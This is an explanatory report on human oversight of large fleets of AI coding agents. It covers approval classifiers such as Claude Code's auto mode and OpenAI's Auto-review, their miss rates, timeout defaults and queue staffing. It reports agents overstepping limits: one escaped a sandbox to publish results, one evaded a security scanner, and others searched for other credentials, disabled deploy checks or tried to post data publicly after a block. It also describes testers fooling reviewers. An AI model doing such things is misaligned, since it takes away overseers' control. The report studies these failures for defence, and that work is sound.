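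The classifier has two stages. In the first, a model gives a one-word verdict without reasoning, under an instruction to err on the side of blocking. If the model allows the action, it runs at once; otherwise, the model reviews the same material again, reasoning step by step before it decides. Here it should block the irreversible deletion, because the request was vague and the developer may have meant only the branches on their own computer.

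The agent then gets the denial with a reason, which in most sessions is now just the name of the rule it broke. It also gets an instruction to look for a safer approach and not to work around the block. The agent might delete only the local branches, or ask the developer which ones to remove. A person has to step in only after three blocks in a row or 20 in one session. Auto mode then pauses and the ordinary permission prompts return, though there may be no one there to answer them.

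### What the classifier reads

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, which are the commands and requests the agent issues. Claude Code removes the agent's explanations, since the classifier might otherwise accept an argument that a deletion was safe because the user had implicitly approved it.

Claude Code also withholds tool results from the classifier, because a web page or file may contain instructions planted by an attacker. A separate program scans those results and warns the agent about anything suspicious. An attacker therefore has to get past the scan, persuade the agent, and have the agent issue a command that the classifier accepts without having read the planted text.

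Anthropic also tested the classifier with other inputs. It did worse on "overeager" actions, in which an agent trying to help goes beyond what the user authorised, when it also received the agent's explanations and the tool results. When it received only the tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked actions the user had clearly asked for.

The drawback of this design is that the classifier often can't tell where the agent got a fact. If the agent cancels a computing job by its number, for example, the classifier can't distinguish a number the agent looked up from one it invented. Anthropic has since given the classifier a little more context, including the project's file of standing instructions and a check for unsaved work before commands that would discard it.

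People who answer agents usually have the opposite problem, because they depend on the agent's account of what happened. Jarmak's suggested format for requests even includes a recommendation, the sort of argument that auto mode withholds from its classifier.

### How often it makes mistakes

Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees, 52 real overeager actions and 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data.

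| | Harmless actions blocked | Overeager actions missed | Data leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes about 95 per cent of the false blocks but more than doubles the share of dangerous actions that get through. This is probably a sensible trade-off for a tool that people can switch off. OpenAI says it also accepted a somewhat lower catch rate for its automated code reviewer, because users bypass a defence that is slow or noisy.

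Seventeen per cent of 52 actions is only about nine, so the true rate for actions like these could be anywhere from about 9 to 30 per cent. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had correctly identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" has asked for a set of proposed changes to be tidied, but hasn't agreed to have the shared history of the code overwritten.

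Newer figures vary widely with the test. In August, Anthropic reported a two-week exercise in which Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding work. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, its miss rate fell from 12 to 7 per cent. Apollo kept some of the attacks secret. Among those, the new version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed and missed about 2 per cent of the attacks the old one had caught, so the improvement extended beyond the examples Anthropic had seen. But the attacks were more malicious than anything the agent would do unprompted, which may have made them easier to recognise than an honest misunderstanding.

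*Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent test, gave auto mode tasks in which the user's aim was clear but the exact target or the possible damage was not. According to BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, the 128 scenarios covered work such as clearing branches and restarting services, and led to 253 actions. Auto mode let through 115 of the 142 dangerous actions (81 per cent) and blocked about 20 per cent of the harmless ones. A model did the initial grading, with some human checks.

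Some of these misses never reached the classifier, because the agent did the damage by editing project files. The scenarios were also deliberately ambiguous, so 81 per cent is not an estimate of the miss rate in everyday work. The result is still worrying for anyone who hopes to replace responders. When an instruction could mean two things, the agent should often pull the cord and ask, and an approval check seems to be a poor substitute for that.

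A command can also look routine while the danger lies in a file it runs, as the setup.py example showed. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a routine command for clearing out old build files. Depending on the project's build file, it can delete either temporary files or the source code and its history. Auto mode's classifier would normally have the contents of a script the agent had just written, but it doesn't receive the contents of files the agent has read. That rule protects the classifier from planted instructions, but it can also hide the harm.

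Their system, Caper, saves a snapshot of the agent's workspace, runs the command with the network off, and gives a model a short report of what the command did. If the model rejects the command, Caper restores the snapshot. The researchers tested it on 102 tasks in which a harmless-looking command started a tool that destroyed a protected file. The file was lost in 7.8 per cent of tasks with Caper and in at least 35.3 per cent with each of six existing systems. Caper blocked only 1 per cent of matching tasks in which the tool was safe.

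One of the six was auto mode, but the researchers ran it with an OpenAI model as the classifier, so the test doesn't measure the product as sold. Caper works only for actions that a snapshot can reverse, which rules out actions such as paying a supplier.

### What the tiers save

The imaginary company illustrates how these error rates affect staffing. The rates are measured, but the workload is invented. The company's 2,000 agents each make 50 calls an hour that need checking, or 100,000 an hour in total. Nearly all of these calls are harmless, and each case that reaches a person takes six minutes.

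| Cases that reach a person | Cases an hour | Responders kept busy |
|---|---|---|
| Every call that needs checking | 100,000 | 10,000 |
| Harmless calls flagged by the fast filter | 8,500 | 850 |
| Harmless calls blocked by both stages | 400 | 40 |
| One in twenty of those blocks | 20 | 2 |

Nobody would spend six minutes on each of 100,000 prompts, but answering them would occupy about 450 people even at 16 seconds each, the median for short prompts in the experiment by Hossain and colleagues.

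The classifier's two stages reduce the number of responders most, and letting the agent try again reduces it from 40 to two in the last step. That step assumes that one block in twenty reaches a person, which is roughly what auto mode's own limit would produce. At 50 checked calls an hour, an agent has a false block about every five hours and reaches 20 blocks after about 100 hours. If it finds another approach each time and never has three blocks in a row, a person hears about only one block in twenty. In shorter sessions, a person might not hear about any.

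The work for two responders adds to the company's existing load, because the agents still send 200 pulls an hour. The extra 20 cases raise the load on the team of 25 from 20 to 22 and the mean wait from 15 seconds to 52, which is manageable. If all 400 blocks reached people, the load would be 60, far more than the same team could handle.

All this assumes that blocks are unrelated, but often they aren't. Anthropic says repeated blocks usually mean the classifier lacks information about the company's systems. Suppose the company moves its customer database to an address that isn't on the classifier's trusted list. Every agent that needs the database could be blocked three times in a row within a few minutes. Up to 2,000 prompts would then arrive together, and adding the new address to the list would resolve them all.

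The classifier can also cause a mass halt. In many sessions, Anthropic's servers now check the agent's actions. If the server gives no verdict on an action, Claude Code blocks it, and after ten responses in a row without a verdict it can stop the agent's turn. This is safer than running the actions unchecked, but a server failure at Anthropic could stop a large share of a customer's agents.

The staffing figures also leave out the dangerous actions the classifier allows. If one checked call in 10,000 were dangerous, the fleet would attempt ten dangerous actions an hour, or 240 a day, and at a 17 per cent miss rate about 40 of those would go through. Hiring more responders wouldn't reduce that number, because they review only the actions the classifier blocks.

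### How OpenAI does it

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, works inside a sandbox, an environment that limits which files and network connections it can reach. Codex normally needs the user's approval to act outside the sandbox. A feature called Auto-review sends the approval request to a second agent instead.

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 agent actions at OpenAI. The agents carried out 9,280 of them inside the sandbox, with no review. Manual approval would have interrupted people for each of the other 720. Instead, an automated reviewer approved 713 and denied seven. After four of the denials the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user.

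At a rate of three in seven rather than one in twenty, the imaginary company's 400 false blocks would send about 170 cases an hour to people and keep 17 responders busy instead of two. Seven denials is a tiny sample, and some of them were presumably right to stop the agent, so 17 isn't a forecast. Still, the difference suggests that a company should measure how often its own agents recover from a denial before it decides how many people to hire.

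Auto-review gives its reviewer more information than auto mode does. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the reviewer sees the user's messages, tool results and the agent's visible updates, but not the agent's hidden reasoning. It can also look up missing information without changing anything. The extra information might help it recognise that a job number is genuine, but also exposes it to planted instructions and to the agent's own account of what it is doing.

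It is hard to tell which company made the better choice. In OpenAI's tests, Auto-review denied 90.3 per cent of synthetic overeager actions. Auto mode denied 83 per cent of real ones, but the two figures are not directly comparable. Auto-review also approved 99.1 per cent of the requests that OpenAI's users had approved. This makes it convenient, but it is weak evidence of good judgement if those users were approving nearly everything.

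Trębacz and colleagues report that testers found ways to mislead the reviewer into approving commands. They also warn that a model hiding its intentions could make its request look harmless or do the damage inside the sandbox, which Auto-review doesn't check. OpenAI advises companies to adjust the sandbox when too many routine actions need review, for example by adding a temporary folder that agents often use. This reduces the reviewer's work without making the reviewer more permissive. Control rooms get similar advice about nuisance alarms.

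Neither auto mode nor Auto-review is well suited to harm that builds up over many steps. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes incidents that occurred when staff began using a model that could work for very long periods. In one, the model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox so that it could publish results its instructions allowed it to post only on the company's internal chat. In another, it got around a security scanner through a series of steps that could each look acceptable alone.

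OpenAI suspended access to the model and built a monitor that follows the whole course of an agent's work. The monitor can pause a session and alert the user, who reviews what happened and either stops the agent or lets it continue. When OpenAI then reran a small set of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged all the ones they missed to be low severity. OpenAI doesn't report the catch rate or how often the monitor pauses a session by mistake.

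Unlike Auto-review, which reduces the need for human responders, the monitor increases it by creating halts that only a person can end. Each halt may also take a long time to answer, because the user has to review hours of work. OpenAI says it made the first version deliberately cautious and has since reduced unnecessary interruptions.

### Can one model check another?

Besanson argues that a check that needs another call to a language model is "structurally suspect". The call can double the time each step takes and has the same unpredictability the check is supposed to limit. He prefers fixed rules about things a computer can read exactly, such as the amount of a purchase order or the identity of the person who placed it. Such a rule takes milliseconds at most, while he estimates that a call to a strong model takes tens of seconds. For checks that must interpret language, he would train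 a simpler classifier that always gives the same answer to the same input.

Auto mode partly addresses the complaint about speed. Fixed rules settle many actions, and the slow reasoning stage runs only on those the fast filter flags, including about one in twelve harmless actions.

The complaint about unpredictability is harder to answer, but a predictable rule can still be wrong. A fixed rule can detect a command that deletes branches, but it can't determine whether "clean up old branches" gave permission for that command. The company would have to ban all such deletions, allow them all or send each one to a person. In Wu and colleagues' example, a rule based only on the command would produce the same result in both projects and be wrong in one.

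Besanson's approach is clearly better where an exact rule is possible. If no agent may ever pay more than €50,000 without approval, there is no reason to let a model interpret the limit. He also thinks checks on absolute prohibitions should accept more false blocks to avoid missing violations, whereas auto mode's second stage does the reverse. Anthropic now has a category of actions, such as sending private data outside the company, that the classifier should never approve, even if the user asks. But the classifier still has to recognise data leaks to block them, and it missed 5.7 per cent of them in the earlier tests.

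The agent and its checker may also have the same blind spots, particularly if one company trained both. Suppose the agents attempt 1,000 dangerous actions and the first check misses 170 of them. A second check with the same miss rate would let through only about 29 if its mistakes were unrelated to those of the first, but all 170 if it made exactly the same mistakes.

The cases Anthropic's classifier missed give some reason for concern, because it often took a vague request as permission for a destructive action, and the agent had presumably read the request the same way. Hiding the agent's explanations from the classifier stops the agent from persuading it to make a mistake, but the classifier can still make the same mistake independently.

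In defence of these systems, the checker has a different job from the agent. Trębacz and colleagues point out that an agent is under pressure to finish its task, so it may treat an approval as an obstacle, while the checker only has to decide whether the action should run. People miss things too, and the testers in Anthropic's study caught very few of the commands that the classifier missed. A company could measure how much checkers' mistakes overlap by giving the same dangerous actions to checkers from different developers and counting how many they all miss. Using a rival's model is at least technically possible, since Wu and colleagues ran auto mode with one.

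### Approving is not repairing

A Toyota team leader can fix a badly fitting part, help a worker catch up or change the standard method, but an approval check can only let an action through or stop it. OpenAI calls Auto-review "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant" because it only changes who considers the requests that already needed approval, without giving the agent access to any new folder or network.

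In one incident that Anthropic describes from its own offices, an agent tried to upload a report to an internal drive. When the upload failed, the agent tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site. Auto mode blocked this and prompted the user to decide what to do next. The block prevented a leak, but the drive still didn't work, and any other agent that needed it would have run into the same problem.

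A denial can still be useful to the agent. In OpenAI's internal use, Codex found an acceptable solution after more than half of the denials it received. A denial helps when there are several ways to do the job, but not when the agent needs something that only a person can provide. If the written refund policy contradicts a manager's instruction, a classifier can approve or block each refund, but it can't decide which one the company wants to follow.

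Authority is a separate difficulty. In auto mode, the user can clear many blocks by telling the agent an action is allowed, but the message has to name the specific thing that makes the action dangerous. According to Anthropic, "you can force-push" isn't enough, because it doesn't name the branch whose history the agent may overwrite. An approval normally covers one action. These rules prevent a casual remark from becoming general permission, but they also require someone with the right authority to write a fairly careful answer.

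An automated responder could also be given the power to restart a failed service, renew an expired password or choose between policies under a manager's written rules. The error rates for auto mode and Auto-review are weak evidence of how well it would do these things. A wrong repair or policy ruling could affect every agent that relies on it, whereas a wrong approval lets one agent carry out one bad action.

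Auto mode may also reduce the number of pulls without answering them. Anthropic says auto mode nudges the agent to keep working without stopping for clarifying questions, unless the user's instructions specifically call for them. Some of those questions are surely unnecessary. But a company that sees fewer interruptions after switching to auto mode can't assume the classifier has dealt with the missing ones, because the agents may be guessing where they used to ask.

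### Did a person ever see it?

Even when an automated responder passes a case on, the case may not reach a person. *The Escalation Path That Routes Back to the Agent*, a practitioner's blog post, describes an unnamed company whose agent had a tool for handing uncertain cases to a human. The tool opened a ticket in the customer-support system. To keep up with demand, the support team had installed a triage agent, which sent the cases it couldn't resolve to a specialist agent. When the specialist agent was unsure, it used the same tool, which opened another ticket in the same system.

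Six months later, an audit found that no person had handled any of the cases it sampled. Both teams had made reasonable decisions, but neither knew that the other's system was part of the same path. The monitoring showed nothing wrong because it recorded whether the tool had created a ticket, which the tool always did. The story is second-hand and can't be checked, but it could plausibly happen in any company that automates its queues one team at a time.

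The post proposes measuring the "human-touch rate", the share of escalated cases in which a person took at least one recorded action before the case was closed. A comment from an employee's own account or a person's change to the ticket's status would count, but the arrival of a ticket in a queue that people could read would not. If the company escalated 400 cases in a week and people took recorded action on 30 of them before closure, the rate would be 7.5 per cent, even though the tool had created a ticket for all 400.

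A low rate isn't always a problem. If the triage agent correctly resolves a request to reset a password, nobody needs to look at it. The company should therefore calculate the rate separately for the cases that its own rules reserve for people, where anything below 100 per cent means the rule isn't working. It also has to stop agents from acting through employees' accounts, or the agents' actions will be counted as human.

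A high rate doesn't prove much about quality, because someone who approves a dangerous request at a glance still counts as having touched it. The rate is more useful alongside planted test cases, which can show whether responders are paying attention. If a planted case comes back resolved and no employee remembers it, the company has found a loop like the one in the story.

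## What should happen when no responder is free?

Some cases will need a person when every responder is busy or asleep, so the software around the agent needs a timeout default, a rule for what happens to the halted action if no answer comes in time. The company also has to decide what to do with the agents still running, because each may add another pull to the queue.

### Four timeout defaults

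Suppose an agent has sent a request to order €50,000 of parts for a factory, and nobody has answered by the deadline. The system can do one of four things.

| Default | What happens at the deadline | Harm if the order was sound | Harm if the order was a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deny | The system refuses the order | The factory may run out of parts | None |
| Allow | The order goes out unreviewed | None | The company may lose most of the money |
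| Hold | The order waits until someone is free | The parts arrive late | Little, but the agent stays halted |
| Safer alternative | The agent orders enough parts for two days | The parts cost more per unit | The company loses a smaller sum |

Let $p$ be the chance that the order is a mistake, $D$ the loss from letting a mistake through and $B$ the loss from refusing a sound order. Denying costs $(1-p)B$ on average and allowing costs $pD$, so denying is better when

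$$p > \frac{B}{B+D}$$

If a mistaken order loses the company €50,000 and a wrongful refusal loses it €500, the company should deny orders whenever more than about one in 100 is a mistake. With two mistakes in 100, allowing costs €1,000 per order on average and denying costs €490. If each hour's delay costs €20, holding an order is cheaper than denying it as long as the wait is under about a day.

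Allowing the action by default also lets an attacker get a harmful action through by flooding the responders with requests and waiting. Under a deny rule, the same flood would delay the company's work, which is usually easier to recover from. The safer alternative is often the best of the four options, but somebody has to design it in advance and make sure it doesn't need approval itself.

### Ten minutes for a purchase order

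Besanson argues that a request should be denied if no one answers it, so his purchasing system refuses any order of €50,000 or more that waits ten minutes without a decision. Until then, a manager can approve, refuse or change the order, and a changed order goes through the same check again.

He argues that if the system let unanswered orders through, the check would stop working whenever the managers were overloaded, which is the opposite of the oversight that the EU's AI Act requires. This seems right, because an order important enough to need a manager's decision still needs one when the managers are busy.

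The argument is much weaker against holding the order. Besanson measures the wait against the reversibility window, which combines how long a decision can wait before the delay becomes costly with how long someone can undo the order after it goes out. A supplier's quote might be open until Friday, and the company might be able to cancel within a day of ordering. The ten minutes needn't match either period, since Besanson lets the company choose the number with its lawyers and managers. If the quote is open until Friday, refusing the order after ten minutes rejects a request that a manager could still have approved a minute later.

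In Besanson's pseudocode, a timeout is also harsher than a manager's refusal, because it ends the agent's whole run, while a refusal leads the agent to make a new plan. If nobody answered the third of an agent's 40 orders, the agent would not reach the last 37. If 2,000 such agents asked at once, 25 managers who took six minutes per order could decide about 40 orders in ten minutes, and the system would end nearly all the other runs.

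Ending the run at least prevents the agent from sending the same order repeatedly. But the system could do that with less disruption by setting the unanswered order aside, rejecting new copies of it, and letting the agent continue with its other orders.

### When stopping does the damage

Denying a request by default is safe only if doing nothing is safe. A robotaxi that requests permission to cross a junction where the traffic lights are out is already in the road, so denying the request leaves it in the way, as the stalled Waymos in San Francisco were. A better default is for the car to pull over where it can do so without help.

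A half-finished database change is harder to handle. Suppose an agent is moving an online shop's customer records to a new database and pulls the cord after moving half of them. Denying the next step leaves the records split between two databases, while allowing it may copy a fault into the other half. Holding the step keeps the shop closed until somebody answers. The agent could undo its work only if it kept the old copy.

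The agent can avoid most of this trouble by asking before it starts, when waiting does little harm. It can also move the records in batches that each leave both databases usable, and halt only between batches. Toyota's fixed-position stop works in much the same way, because the line stops where each worker has finished a complete job.

Besanson's list of regulated uses includes cases that don't fit his rule. In critical infrastructure, he would have a person review any action that affects backup capacity. If an agent proposes to start a standby pump because the main one is failing, and no reviewer answers before the timeout, the standby pump stays off. For essential services, he would have people review refusals. If an agent proposes to refuse someone's claim for benefits and no reviewer answers, the system blocks the refusal, and the claimant gets neither a payment nor a decision they can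 appeal.

A company therefore needs to choose a separate default for each kind of action. The default should be the state the company could stay in longest with the least harm, which won't always be the one in which the agent does nothing.

### What current tools do

Claude Code mostly denies an action when nobody is free to review it. When Anthropic launched auto mode, an unattended run ended if the classifier blocked too many actions, because there was nobody to ask. By November 2026 Anthropic had relaxed this. According to its documentation, the blocked action now doesn't run, but Claude keeps working.

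The change means that a few blocked steps no longer ruin a long job, but it also removes a limit that existed partly to stop an overeager or compromised agent from repeatedly trying to get the same result. If each attempt had an independent 17 per cent chance of getting past the classifier, at least one of three attempts would succeed 43 per cent of the time, and at least one of ten 84 per cent of the time. These figures are probably too high, since a classifier that blocks one attempt is likely to block similar ones, but the risk still grows with the number of attempts.

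Claude Code also denies actions when the classifier is unavailable. According to Anthropic's guide to error messages, Claude usually retries after a few seconds, and the guide suggests doing read-only tasks if the fault continues. When Anthropic's servers run the check, Claude Code sometimes pauses before returning a denial to delay the next attempt. Ten missing verdicts in a row stop the agent's turn in an ordinary session and end an unattended run with an error. Being stricter about missing verdicts than about repeated blocks makes some sense, because an agent whose classifier still works can continue with whatever the classifier allows.

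If a separate safety filter rejects the request to the classifier, Claude Code tells the agent that nobody has judged the action unsafe and that it should continue with other tasks. Other tools should tell an agent the same thing when its pull times out. An agent has reason to change its plan after a refusal, but silence may only mean that the responders are busy.

For automated pipelines, Claude Code has a mode called dontAsk, which denies every action that would otherwise need a person's approval. It also disables the tool the agent uses to ask the user questions, so the agent can't send a pull that way. Applications built with Anthropic's Agent SDK, a developer toolkit, can use the same mode, and it denies even calls that the organisation has said a person must approve. No run gets stuck overnight waiting for an answer, but an agent in doubt has to guess or leave the work undone.

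Claude Code can hold an action too. A guide on the third-party site skills.sh describes an option called "defer", which makes Claude Code exit at a chosen action and pass the decision to software run by the company using it. That software can show the request to a person and resume the session once that person decides. This suits long waits because the agent doesn't have to keep running, but the company has to write its own rule for when to stop waiting.

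Anthropic has changed at least one timeout in Claude Code. Claude Code used to wait 60 seconds for a user connected from another device to confirm that an expensive model could use paid credits, then continue with the default model if the user didn't respond. It can now end the turn instead, and users can choose how long the question stays open. The old rule let the work continue, but someone who had chosen the expensive model might not have wanted the cheaper one to finish the job.

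Luo and Leon-Garcia (2026), in *Agent-Native Applications*, know of no widely adopted protocol for how an agent should pause for a person, what the person should see and how work should resume. In their prototype, a company lists the actions that need approval and sets limits for the whole run. Their short example allows 180 seconds of running time, but it sets no deadline for the reviewer and has no rule for what happens without an answer. If the clock keeps running during the review, a reviewer who takes four minutes will answer after the run has ended. They tested the prototype with a script that approved every request, so they didn't find out how it would handle a slow reviewer.

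### What a long halt costs

A halted agent can block other agents by holding records they need. Programs that share a database often lock the records they are changing so that nothing else can change them. On an ordinary day, the imaginary company with 2,000 agents has about 21 halted. If each held a lock that four other agents needed, about 105 agents would be idle in total. The responder may also need the locked records to fix the problem, and then neither can proceed. Agents should therefore release their locks before they halt, which is another reason to halt only between batches.

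An agent may also have started helper agents. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* warns that helpers can keep running unnoticed after their parent stops, and recommends shutting them down with it. A halt should likewise pause any helper whose work depends on the answer. The report also suggests limiting how long each agent can exist, so that abandoned helpers don't run indefinitely. But if time spent halted counts toward that limit, the system will shut down agents that reach it while waiting for an answer. This has the same effect as denying their requests, even though nobody decided to deny them.

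The longer an agent waits, the more outdated its question may become. If a manager takes four hours to approve an order, the price may have risen or another agent may have bought the parts. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends rechecking an agent's authority at every sensitive action, especially after a delay. The agent should also record the facts its request depends on, such as the price and the stock level, and recheck them before it acts on the answer. If they have changed, it has to ask again, so slow answers create more work for the responders.

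Repeated requests can create even more work. In the burst of 2,000 pulls, the average agent waits about four hours. If each agent sent a reminder every ten minutes, the responders would get about 48,000 reminders. Spending ten seconds on each would take 133 hours, on top of the 200 hours they need to answer the pulls themselves. An agent that doubled the interval after each reminder would send four in four hours instead of 24. Attaching every reminder to the original pull would be better still, because nobody would have to read it separately.

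### Slowing the rest of the fleet

Back-pressure means slowing or pausing agents because the responders' queue is too long. The Gradient Institute, which wrote *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* for the Australian government in August 2026, proposes basing back-pressure on reviewer capacity thresholds. The imaginary company shows how these thresholds might work.

First, the company sets a sustainable load for its 25 responders. Each can answer ten pulls an hour, so the company might set the limit at nine each, or 225 an hour for the team. It would need a lower limit for irreversible decisions, which may take more than six minutes each.

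Next, the company measures the queue's age, which is how long the oldest unanswered pull has been waiting. On an ordinary day, about one pull in 20,000 waits ten minutes, or one every 100 hours. A wait that long is a reliable sign of trouble, but it can appear late. If an update made every agent pull 50 per cent more often, the team would get 300 pulls an hour and answer 250, and the wait would take about 50 minutes to reach ten minutes. The company would notice sooner by counting arrivals, because about 50 pulls would come in the first ten minutes instead of the usual 33.

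Once the load is over the limit, the company should probably stop launching new tasks first, because a task that hasn't begun holds no locks. It can then pause running agents at safe points. At the current rate of 0.15 pulls an hour per agent, it would have to pause 500 agents, leaving 1,500 that together send 225 pulls an hour.

The Gradient Institute would pause low-priority agents, but the choice should also depend on how often each agent pulls. Pausing 100 agents that each pull once an hour removes as many pulls as pausing 1,000 that each pull once every ten hours. The company should start with the agents that do the least valuable work per pull.

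When the queue is short again, the company restarts the paused agents in small groups. The threshold for restarting should be lower than the one for pausing, or the fleet may keep switching between paused and running. Control rooms also use two thresholds for alarm floods.

Besanson suggests summarising the rules in agents' instructions so that agents propose fewer actions that break the rules or need approval. He argues that halving the number of requests this way would help an overloaded team more than hiring would. However, these summaries wouldn't reduce pulls from agents that have met a real problem.

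Back-pressure can't do much about agents that have already halted. If an expired password stops all 2,000 within a minute, no agents are left to pause. If the fault spreads more slowly, the company can pause the agents that are about to use the database.

### Caps, reserves and drills

A cap on running agents prevents some overloads from starting. If $c$ responders each give $\mu$ answers an hour, each running agent sends $\nu$ pulls an hour and the company wants to use a share $u$ of its responders' time, the largest fleet it should run is

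$$N_{\max} = \frac{u\,c\,\mu}{\nu}$$

With 25 responders and 90 per cent of their time in use, this gives a cap of 2,250 agents. With five responders at night, the cap is 450, and even then agents would wait several minutes on average because a small team copes less well with random variation. The cap therefore has to change with the number of people on duty. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* and Luo and Leon-Garcia both recommend limits on how many helpers agents can start, but a fixed limit won't fall when fewer responders are on duty.

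Some tasks need far more help than the example assumes. In one of Luo and Leon-Garcia's test applications, a simulated supply chain with five agents needed human review an average of 9.3 times per run. At six minutes each, those reviews would take 56 minutes, so one responder could support about one run an hour. This was only a demonstration, but it shows that a company may need to cap the number of runs well before it has thousands of agents.

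Reserve staff can raise the cap for a few hours. Ten extra people would bring the team to 35, enough to handle 300 pulls an hour with the usual spare capacity. Reserves need the authority to act as well as to answer, and the Gradient Institute's list includes stopping an agent, removing its access to a tool and rolling back actions. They also need practice. The institute recommends keeping some decisions for people so that they don't lose their skills, and a company could train its reserves on these decisions. Even so, 35 responders would take nearly six hours to reach the last of 2,000 agents.

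Drills with planted errors can show whether the limits are right. The Gradient Institute suggests comparing how many errors people catch under normal load with how many they catch when they have plenty of time. If they catch 30 out of 40 with plenty of time but only 18 on a busy day, the workload probably accounts for 12 of the misses. The other ten need a different remedy, such as better prompts or training. The company could repeat the test at six, eight and ten answers an hour to find the rate at which judgement gets worse, then set its limit below that.

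The agents need drills too. The institute recommends delaying responses and making services fail in a test system to see whether the problems spread. A company could leave 50 test agents unanswered for an hour and check whether they release their locks, how many reminders they send, and whether they notice that an answer is out of date.

### Does back-pressure waste the agents' speed?

Back-pressure deliberately slows agents down, and companies use agents because they work fast. This is a serious objection when the overload is short. If the 50 per cent rise in pulls lasted three hours, pausing 500 agents for that time would lose 1,500 hours of work. Without the pause, the queue would grow to about 110 pulls and the wait to 26 minutes, but agents would lose only about 300 hours to the extra waiting, including the waiting while the queue cleared.

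Pausing is then worthwhile only if a 26-minute wait would do real harm, or if five hours of answering at full speed would make the responders careless. The wait would do real harm to purchase orders with a ten-minute limit, but the company could answer those first and let less urgent pulls wait.

The objection is much weaker when the overload is permanent. With ten responders, the fleet of 2,000 settles at about 1,000 running agents, and each pull waits about ten hours. With 900 agents, the same machine-repair model gives about 887 running at any moment and a mean wait of three minutes. The company would lose only about 11 per cent of its output by running the smaller fleet, because responders are the bottleneck in the larger one, and a task that needs help once would finish about ten hours sooner.

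Agents that almost never pull can keep running at full speed even during an overload, because pausing them would barely shorten the queue.

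## How do unanswered halts get routed around?

A timeout default settles what happens to one halted action, but the agent may still look for another way to the same result. Workers and users may decide that the signal isn't worth the trouble and stop using it or switch it off, and organisations may receive a warning and carry on. The evidence also includes cases where somebody did answer or the agent never asked, and some of these are among the best documented.

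### Two pulls a week

In 2007 the BBC reported that workers at Toyota's plant in Georgetown, Kentucky, pulled the andon cord about 2,000 times a week, while workers at Ford's truck plant in Dearborn, Michigan, pulled theirs twice a week. The article, quoted in Lean Blog's *2,000 vs. 2*, blamed "generations of mistrust" between Ford's workers and managers. Ford probably had more problems than that, because the Dearborn plant was brand new and a new line usually has more problems than an old one.

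Workers have little reason to pull a cord if nobody comes, so slow response could also explain what is attributed to mistrust. But Jeffrey Liker told Lean Blog that Ford had prepared for this at Dearborn. It worked with former Toyota people for a couple of years before the plant opened, and it created team leaders who had no station of their own and could answer pulls. Ford's finance department then compared Dearborn with another plant that built the same trucks without team leaders, and warned that it would abolish the role unless its value was proven. Liker thinks mistrust is an accurate but incomplete explanation. He believes the Dearborn approach would have worked with more time, though he says he can't prove it.

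If slow response had been the main cause, pulls should have started high and fallen as workers learned that nobody came. If workers mistrusted managers from the start, pulls should have been rare from the first week. We can't tell which happened from a single figure for each plant. Liker's account makes mistrust the likelier starting point, but the threat to the team leaders could have added a response problem later. A leader who gets two calls a week looks idle, so a finance department might cut the job, and workers who pulled the cord would then have to wait.

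A company with AI agents could make the same mistake if it cut its responders because pulls were rare. Before cutting them, it should give some agents tasks with known faults and count how many agents ask for help.

### Users who turn off the prompts

The user is the one who answers permission prompts, so a user who turns them off is more like a team leader who disconnects the lamp than a worker who stops pulling the cord. Anthropic reported that by June 2026, 49.5 per cent of active users of the command-line version of Claude Code had written a rule that let some shell commands (typed instructions to the computer) run without a prompt. That share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Sixty-two per cent of users had either bypassed prompts or chosen "don't ask again" for shell commands, and 25 per cent of interactive sessions began with prompts off.

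The 62 per cent includes people who may have done this only once, perhaps for a harmless command. The figure for sessions is more worrying, because before the work began those users had already given up the chance to refuse anything. It could still overstate how many people do this, since a few heavy users may account for many sessions.

Many of the rules were also very broad. Anthropic says that 5 per cent allowed any shell command and another 43 per cent allowed a program such as Python, which can run almost anything. It is unclear whether these are shares of all users or only of those who had written a rule. If they are shares of all users, nearly every rule was broad. Otherwise, about a quarter of all users had a broad one. Someone who writes such a rule to stop one annoying prompt also stops the prompts for deleting files and sending data.

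Anthropic's figures don't include people's reasons for turning off prompts. Boredom is probably one, since people approve nearly every prompt. Another is that an agent with prompts on stops whenever its user leaves the desk, so anyone who wants work done overnight has to turn them off or find a substitute. A sandbox is one substitute, but Anthropic concedes that users have to configure it for each new capability, while skipping the prompts takes no upkeep.

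Auto mode ignores the broadest rules but leaves them in the settings file, so they apply again as soon as the user switches to another mode. A rule that someone wrote in a hurry can therefore let a dangerous command through months later.

### Agents that try another way

Several incidents in Anthropic's internal log began with an ordinary obstacle. One agent got an authentication error partway through a task and started searching the user's settings and files for other credentials. Another tried to deploy software, failed a preliminary check, and ran the command again with the check turned off. The agent that tried to publish a report on a public site had first failed to upload it to an internal drive.

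Each of these agents met a fault or a check and tried to get past it when it should have asked for help. None had sent a pull that went unanswered. Anthropic chose the incidents to illustrate what auto mode is meant to block, so we can't infer from them how often agents try to get past problems this way.

In auto mode, a blocked agent is instructed to treat the boundary in good faith and find a safer path, but a safer path can be hard to distinguish from a workaround. If the internal drive is down, saving the report in another approved folder is a safer path and posting it publicly is a workaround, although both get the report to its readers. An agent has to understand why the block exists to tell the difference, and the name of a rule may not be enough. Anthropic doesn't report how often agents follow the instruction, and it sets limits on repeated denials partly because some agents may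 not.

Delegation is a less obvious way around a block. An agent's helper receives its instructions as if they came from the user, so a task the user never requested can look fully authorised. Auto mode's classifier therefore checks the task when the agent hands it over, and reviews everything the helper did before the results go back. If that review finds a problem, the agent still gets the results, with a warning attached.

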